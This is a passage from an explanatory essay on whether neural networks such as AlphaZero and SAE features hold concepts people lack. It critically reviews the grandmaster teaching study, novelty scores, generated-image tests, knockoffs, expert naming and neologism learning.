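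Those directions needn't be concepts, though. A rank counts every direction equally, whether the activations vary a lot along it or hardly at all. The difference could also come from the positions rather than from anything unfamiliar in the network. Schut and colleagues argue against this because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input, but a lower input rank doesn't rule it out. Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no inputs, passes both on, and adds a third number that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the data contain only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rank is 2 before and after this step. Adding (1, 1) leaves the input rank at 2 but raises the rank after the step to 3, even though the only change is that two familiar things now occur together.

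### From a preferred line of play to a vector

To choose positions, Schut and colleagues next took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale. At that gap, the stronger version is expected to score about 61 percent against the weaker. The researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves, since whatever makes the difference must have been learned late and is probably complex.

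For each position, the search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. The researchers looked for a direction that separates them. If zₜ⁺ is the network's activations at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same step of a worse one, they find the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

As in the linear explanations, minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries at zero. (Taken literally, the zero vector meets these conditions, so a working version also has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference.)

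Suppose a layer has only two units. Their activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the worse one. If the difference has to be at least 1 at each step, the answer is v = (1, 0), which separates the two lines using the first unit alone.

This inequality covers plans that increase something, such as the activity of the pieces, and is reversed for plans that prevent something. To narrow the possible answers, Schut and colleagues added further lines that are worse than the preferred one and branch off from it at later moves.

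The method uses no labels, so the vectors aren't limited to concepts people have already named. But it finds a vector whether or not there is a concept behind it, because a few dozen inequalities only loosely constrain a vector in a layer with 16,384 dimensions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represented known concepts or applied to only one position.

### Can another network learn it?

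Their first filter was teachability. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on and that helps with a new task. If a vector stands for a concept, a student who learns from some examples of it should do better on others.

The examples, called prototypes, are positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers chose the latest version that picked the same best move as the final one in fewer than 20 percent of the test prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then measured how often the two picked the same best move on prototypes left out of training. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

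Students learned much more from the prototypes than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They must have relied on something recognisable in the positions rather than calculating the answers, because they picked their moves without any search.

It is less clear that the students learned one specific concept. Students trained on prototypes outperformed those trained on random positions even when tested on random positions. The prototypes may simply be good teaching material, perhaps because they come from positions that an almost fully trained AlphaZero still got wrong.

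Teachability also can't show that people lack a concept. The published learning curves use a student from 16,000 steps into training, while McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became easier to predict only from about 32,000 steps. If the two training runs are comparable, the student still had a lot to learn about chess that people already know.

The filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. The journal article links this figure to the 20 percent rule for choosing the student, so some vectors may have been removed because no earlier version qualified as a student rather than because teaching failed.

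### What the novelty score measures

The second filter was meant to remove concepts that people already have. It asks whether a vector is easier to rebuild from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from directions found in human games. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in the activations and ranks them by how much of the activations lies along them. Let h₁, h₂, … be these directions for human games and a₁, a₂, … the ones for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a vector v, using the first k directions of each, is

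min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

where the weights β and γ are chosen to make each error as small as possible. (The journal article's notation takes the directions from the part of the decomposition that has one entry per position, but only directions with one entry per unit can add up to v.) The score is positive if AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. Schut and colleagues computed it for various values of k and kept a vector only if the score was positive for all of them.

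This removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those also counted as novel.

The score resembles the residuals of Zhou and colleagues, but their directions came from labelled concepts such as "wall" and "sofa". Here, both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's activations, without human labels. The "human" directions describe how AlphaZero encodes positions that people have reached, and this encoding can differ from what people know in two ways.

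First, a position from a human game may contain something that neither player noticed. If AlphaZero's network responds to a kind of long-term queen sacrifice, it may respond whenever the sacrifice is possible, including in games between people who have never thought of it. The direction would then be part of the "human" set, and the filter might reject a concept that is new.

Second, people may know an idea but rarely play it. A grandmaster may understand a slow plan but avoid it because it is hard to carry out with limited time. The plan would be rare in human games and common in AlphaZero's, so it could be mistaken for a new one.

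The score also depends on how prominent a direction is, as well as whether it is present. Take v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and suppose the main directions in human games are, in order of prominence, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). AlphaZero's games have the same three directions in a different order: (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0).

| k | Error, human games | Error, AlphaZero's games | Novelty score |
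|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1 or 2, v seems new, although the human games contain everything needed to rebuild it. Layer 19 has thousands of directions, so the same can happen there if the largest k is smaller than the number of directions in the human games. A positive score may then mean only that something is more common or more pronounced in AlphaZero's games.

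AlphaZero's games also had an advantage, because the researchers found the vectors in positions from those games. It would help to know how many vectors found the same way in human games would pass the filter. The score would mean very little if nearly three quarters of those passed too, but it would be much more convincing if hardly any did.

### Teaching four grandmasters

For the most direct evidence, Schut and colleagues turned to four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. If they lack a concept, probably very few people have it.

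The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. A puzzle was a prototype position, and the correct answer was the move that AlphaZero chose.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The study randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The players never saw a concept's name or description, or any label showing which puzzles belonged together. Each player studied different concepts, so the study covered 13 in all.

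| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant.

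That standard error seems too small. If eight whole-number changes are positive, three are zero and two are negative, and the average is 0.85, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be significant at the usual threshold, but not by a wide margin. A simpler test that only counts the 8 improvements against the 2 declines gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues say the sample is small and the study should count only as a proof of concept.

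A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the players learned. The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions, but the article describes no such group for the grandmasters. After a dozen puzzles where the answer was a quiet, odd-looking move, a strong player might start looking for moves like that in every position. This would raise the player's score in the third phase even if they hadn't grasped the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players of this level, who routinely look for hidden ideas.

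One could separate the two explanations by giving some players puzzles for one concept and others the same number of puzzles for a different concept, then testing everyone on the first concept. If only the first group improved, they would have learned something specific to that concept.

### Familiar ideas in an unfamiliar combination

The players' comments suggest that they found something unusual in the puzzles. They called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". Even after seeing AlphaZero's solution, one player described an idea as very nice but hard to spot.

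In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6 to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to e3, so the only difference is the pawn's position, which weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 by the usual count, and gets a better long-term position but no immediate attack. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with the pawn on h6 but would be losing if it were still on h7.

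Chess players already know every part of this plan, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The combination surprised the grandmaster, especially the queen sacrifice for a slow, positional advantage. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found often combine known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. They suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more easily between parts of the board.

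None of this rules out a new concept, since a combination of familiar parts can itself be new. But the same combination has to recur, and it isn't clear from the examples that it does. In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn push in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues say both puzzles involve plans that improve the placement of the pieces and lead to an unconventional sacrifice, which would fit a great many plans in chess. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what exactly the two have in common.

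The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. This improvement is consistent with grasping what the puzzles share, but also with learning to look for surprising sacrifices. The vector may also be polysemantic. The extra inequalities from worse lines of play make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Schut and colleagues built a graph linking the vector to human chess concepts. The vector had a positive link to "space", the amount of the board a side controls, which fits plans that gain space. It was also linked to recapturing pieces. The graph shows which familiar concepts tend to go with the new one, but not how much of the vector they account for.

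One could measure that by rebuilding the vector from the directions of known chess concepts, which probes like those of McGrath and colleagues provide, and seeing what is left. Unlike the novelty score, this remainder would be relative to a human vocabulary. A small remainder would mean that the vector is mostly a combination of known concepts, but a large one could still come from a missing label or from noise in the vector.

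So the study gives fairly good evidence that AlphaZero finds plans that world champions miss, and some evidence that the champions can learn to find more such plans from examples. It gives much weaker evidence that a particular vector stands for a single concept that people lacked, because a player who misses a move may know the idea behind it and not think of using it in that position.

Human chess knowledge also changes over time. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed several of AlphaZero's recurring ideas in their book *Game Changer* (2019), and researchers have since asked whether human players have adopted such ideas. A concept missing from older grandmaster games may already be familiar to players who have studied AlphaZero.

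Independent researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They could apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, and test its concepts on more players. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, which would show them why their plan fails as well as which plan the program chooses.

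## What further evidence separates a new concept from a missing label?

A large remainder makes a new concept more likely, but how much more depends on how often other causes also leave a large remainder. Suppose that 5 percent of poorly explained units hold a new concept. Suppose also that after researchers enlarge the vocabulary, a large remainder is still present in 90 percent of those units and in 20 percent of the rest.

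Out of 1,000 poorly explained units, 50 hold a new concept, and 45 of those keep their remainder. Of the other 950, 190 keep theirs. A unit that keeps its remainder therefore has a 45 in 235 chance, or about 19 percent, of holding a new concept.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them. With the 90 percent held fixed, the table shows how the chance of a new concept changes with the starting share and with how often a remainder survives for other reasons.

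| Poorly explained units that hold a new concept | Survives in 20% of the rest | Survives in 50% | Survives in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| 20% | 53% | 31% | 22% |

The last column may be the most realistic, because the longer list of labels that La Rosa and Gilpin tried barely reduced the uncovered firing. Most units probably still had a large remainder, whatever its cause. If so, a surviving remainder is hardly evidence of a new concept.

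Further tests can raise the chance that a remaining unit has a new concept by ruling out other causes. Suppose the 190 units without a new concept divide as follows, and each test removes all the units with one cause but none with a new concept. These numbers are also made up.

| Rival cause | Units | Test | Chance of a new concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading score or description | 30 | Checks on the score, generated images | 22% |
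| Noise or luck | 30 | Comparison with random firing, knockoffs | 26% |
| Unsuitable pictures | 20 | Counting relevant examples | 29% |
| Badly extracted feature | 40 | Stability across training runs | 39% |
| Missing label | 70 | Asking experts to name the feature | 100% |

No real test is this reliable. But even with perfect tests for the other four causes, a missing label would still be more likely than a new concept until someone tried to name the feature.

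### Deleting a label on purpose

Researchers could measure how well a remainder works as a signal by using concepts they already know:

1. Choose units that a single label, such as "dog", fits well on fresh pictures.
2. Delete that label from the vocabulary, along with synonyms and close relatives such as "puppy" and "poodle".
3. Search for new explanations and count how many of the dog units now have a remainder large enough to attract attention.
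4. Count how often the same happens for other units and for fake units that fire at random.

If the remainder flagged 45 of 50 dog units but also 40 of 50 fake ones, it would be a poor signal. A result like this is quite likely, because no short formula fits random firing well either.

Researchers could tell dog units from fake ones by checking whether the unexplained firing follows a pattern. They could train a classifier on half of the pictures to predict where a unit fires outside its formula, then test it on the other half. The classifier should succeed for the dog units and fail for the fake ones.

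The result would also depend on how much of the vocabulary they delete. Suppose it still contains "animal", and the only animals in the pictures are dogs, cats and horses. The search can then return "(animal AND NOT cat) AND NOT horse", which covers exactly the dogs and leaves no remainder. A new concept that people could define from familiar ones would go undetected in the same way.

No one seems to have published this test. The missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues is similar, but it deletes half of the correct concept's labels to see whether a score falls, rather than removing the concept from the vocabulary and repeating the search.

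*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes a related check for units that detect things outside a model's training vocabulary. The method labels every unit from a list that adds common words to that vocabulary. It then tests a label such as "rug" by using the activations of the units with that label to pick the picture of a rug out of several. This can confirm that a model has a concept it was never given a word for, but only if the researchers' list already includes that word.

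The deleted-label test would have a similar limit. Deleting a label only creates a missing label, so the test could measure how well a remainder detects concepts outside the vocabulary, but not how well it separates new concepts from familiar ones. The success rate for dogs might also overstate the rate for concepts that are rarer or harder to recognise.

### Does the score notice errors?

A remainder means little if the score used to measure it doesn't change when the concept's labels are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores by deleting labels and, separately, by adding false labels to random inputs until the concept had about twice as many. A good score should fall in both tests.

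They tested 18 ways of scoring an explanation on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 percent of the units in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC, a measure designed for rare categories. The table shows the share of real units for which some of the scores fell.

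| Score | Half of the labels deleted | False labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Activation coverage | 99% | 0% |
| Detection accuracy | 46% | 100% |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 53% | 100% |

Adding labels never lowered coverage, because coverage is measured only where the unit is active. Someone who relied on coverage alone could make the unexplained remainder disappear with a label as vague as "object". Detection accuracy has the opposite bias, towards labels that are too narrow.

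Most of the failures involved rare concepts. If a concept applies to 1 picture in 1,000, doubling its labels changes the labelling of only 1 picture in 1,000, so a score that measures the share of correctly labelled pictures barely changes. This matters for SAE features, many of which fire rarely.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested which scores ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using units whose concepts they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81. They suspect IoU does worse because turning activations into yes-or-no masks discards information.

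These checks can rule out a score that misses one kind of error. They don't test whether a concept is new, because a score that passes them still falls whenever the label fits badly, whatever the reason.

Even with a sound score, a remainder may come from a close but imperfect match to a familiar concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares 36 SAEs with the 26 letters of the alphabet. For each of the 936 pairs, it looks for the SAE's closest match to the group of tokens (words or word fragments) that begin with that letter. The two groups roughly coincided in only 5 percent of pairs. In 55 percent, the SAE's group contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large.

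At that size, the letter would have an IoU of only about 0.36. But the SAEs had learned something like "the letter near the start", which is hardly a new concept. Because the mismatch was common across the 36 SAEs, training another one wouldn't rule out this cause. Tests on held-out data didn't reveal the gap either.

### Testing descriptions on generated images

A description may fit a unit only because of the pictures in the probing dataset. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by giving the description to an image generator and running the new pictures through the network. It then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its scores is the AUC that INVERT uses, computed here between the generated and control pictures.

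The method was tested on output units of four image classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. Correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to chance. The units also responded similarly to generated and real pictures of the same class, so the high scores probably aren't due to peculiarities of generated images.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three ways of describing units in the second-to-last layers of six models. INVERT's labels had average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.96, CLIP-Dissect's had 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's free-form descriptions had 0.44 to 0.65. In a ResNet-18, descriptions generally scored worse in earlier layers with every method.

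A low score does not by itself show that a unit detects something people have no concept of. The score may be low because the description is vague and difficult for an image generator to draw, as with "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are typical of descriptions MILAN often produced. It may also be low because the unit is in an early layer and responds to simple visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

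A high score doesn't rule out a new concept either. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly for dogs and for something nobody recognises. If the control photographs include no dogs, but 5 percent of them show the unrecognised thing, the label "dog" gets an AUC of 0.975 even though it leaves out the other thing the unit detects.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this weakness is hard to avoid. CoSy treats only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, but some control photographs may show it too. It therefore needs a score that is robust to missing labels, and such a score also does not penalize a description for being too narrow. One remedy they suggest is to have another model label all the pictures.

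So CoSy can rule out a familiar description that works only on the original pictures, but it can't test for a concept nobody can describe, because the image generator needs a prompt.

*From Activation to Specificity* (2026) tests descriptions of visual responses in the human brain, and counts the verified examples of each concept in the measured data. When there are only a few, a description's score is not very informative, whether it is high or low. Researchers could use the same count to check whether a probing dataset is suitable for testing a familiar label, but they can't count examples of a concept they don't recognise.

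### Ruling out luck with knockoffs

Among thousands of SAE features, some will seem related to almost any outcome by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The knockoffs imitate how the features correlate with one another, but they carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features already provide. A model then predicts the outcome from the real features and the knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight of feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight of its knockoff, the feature's score is

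Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method selects every feature that scores at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

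Enkhbayar applied this to the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of the SAE's 32,768. With q set to 10 percent, the method selected the 129 features that scored at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

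Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent carry no relevant signal doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It may fail to select a feature that largely duplicates another, even if both are related to sentiment. The limit on false discoveries also depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates this with a normal distribution, which poorly fits features that are often exactly zero and never negative.

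Knockoffs can show that the link between a feature and an outcome is probably not due to chance, but this experiment doesn't show whether a feature represents a new concept. A feature for the word "terrible" could easily pass, while one for an unfamiliar concept unrelated to sentiment should fail. Testing only the most active features also leaves out rare ones.

Researchers could adapt the method by adding annotations for familiar concepts to the prediction model. A feature that still passed would probably contain information about the outcome that those annotations don't. This would make it a better candidate for a new concept, though the information could still come from a familiar concept missing from the annotations.

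### Can experts name it?

If people in a field already have a concept, an expert should often be able to name it from examples. Researchers could show experts inputs where a feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and ask what distinguishes them. Some examples should be inputs where the feature is active but the best explanation doesn't account for it. Other people can then test the suggested name by using it to predict the feature's activity on new inputs.

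It is also worth asking the experts to sort new examples without using a name. Oikarinen and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel in which people saw a group of pictures that strongly activated a unit and judged whether a new picture was similar. This can work even for a visual pattern that is hard to put into words. Combining the two tasks gives four main outcomes:

| Do the experts offer a name? | Can they sort new examples? | Likely explanation |
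|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it predicts the activity | Yes | Missing label |
| Yes, but it doesn't predict the activity | No | They saw a theme that isn't there |
| No | Yes | A pattern without a name, possibly a new concept |
| No | No | Noise, a polysemantic feature or a concept they can't grasp |

The third row is the most promising, but experts have to sort the examples better than chance. Someone guessing on 20 two-choice examples will get at least 15 right about 2 percent of the time. The wrong answers should also share the feature's familiar labels. Otherwise, experts might succeed by noticing, for example, that all the right answers contain water.

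Experts who can sort the examples but not name them may already have had the concept. A chess player can recognise a type of position without a word for it. To find out whether the experts learned something, researchers would need before-and-after tests like those in the grandmaster study, plus a comparison group.

Many existing studies with people address an easier question. Kopf and colleagues criticise the usual practice of having people describe only the pictures that activate a unit most, because it ignores the unit's weaker activations. Studies with people also often rely on crowd workers, whose answers can't show whether a feature is new to experts.

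### Coining a word for it

Another approach is to give the concept a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts because, with existing words, they tend to see familiar ideas. If researchers call a unit's concept "sentiment", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

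Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to think and communicate with. The word "house", for example, makes it easy to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their case for new words therefore doesn't depend on machines having concepts that people can't express.

One way to teach a language model a new word is to add it to the model's vocabulary and train only the word's embedding. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with two responses, one that shows the intended meaning and one that doesn't.

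Most of their experiments teach the model a human concept, such as a longer response. One instead starts from the model's own ratings. The language model Gemma rated its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" that word, Gemma gave them an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A sample response to the first request was effusive, and one to the second was a refusal, so people could describe at least part of the difference in ordinary words.

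*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved a small Gemma model 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

They also asked Gemma what each word meant. A stronger model turned Gemma's answers into a description, which the researchers put in the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions averaged 83 percent, so they captured much of what the words did.

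A gap between the scores of a new word and its description doesn't mean that ordinary language can't express the concept, because the model may have described it badly. The largest gap was for a word that made the model use "like" more often. The model failed to describe this concept, although anyone could do so in one sentence, and its description scored only 32 percent, compared with 103 percent for the new word.

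Strange descriptions are also weak evidence of a new concept. When asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini. People don't use "lack" this way, but brevity is a familiar concept.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, saw something similar with Mistral 7B. When asked about a word trained to produce answers suitable for children, the model sometimes invented words such as "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word. An ordinary instruction also worked better than the new word for this concept (86 percent compared with 69 percent).

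Hewitt and colleagues also tested a less familiar concept. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this concept, but they probably couldn't recognise such answers by reading them. Using the word produced a more probable answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead.

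However, brevity could again explain much of this. The researchers trained the word together with a word for short answers and another for answers with many numbers. Asking only for a short answer produced a more probable answer 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than asking for a probable answer directly.

The word did seem to add something else. When they asked for answers with many numbers, 10 percent were more probable than the reference, and this rose to 24 percent when they also asked for probable answers. The share of short answers stayed at about 4 percent, so brevity can't explain the increase. The cause is unclear and could still be something familiar.

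None of these experiments started from an unexplained feature. To start from one, researchers could collect answers on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and train a word on the difference. If using the word activated the feature in answers to new questions, the feature would be unlikely to be noise.

Success wouldn't rule out a polysemantic feature, since one word can have several unrelated meanings. It also wouldn't show that anyone understood the feature. *VASAE* (2026), which names each SAE feature after the vocabulary token closest to its direction, similarly notes that such a name identifies the feature but doesn't explain it. A model may fail to describe even a habit of saying "like", so people would still have to study the answers themselves before ruling out a missing label.
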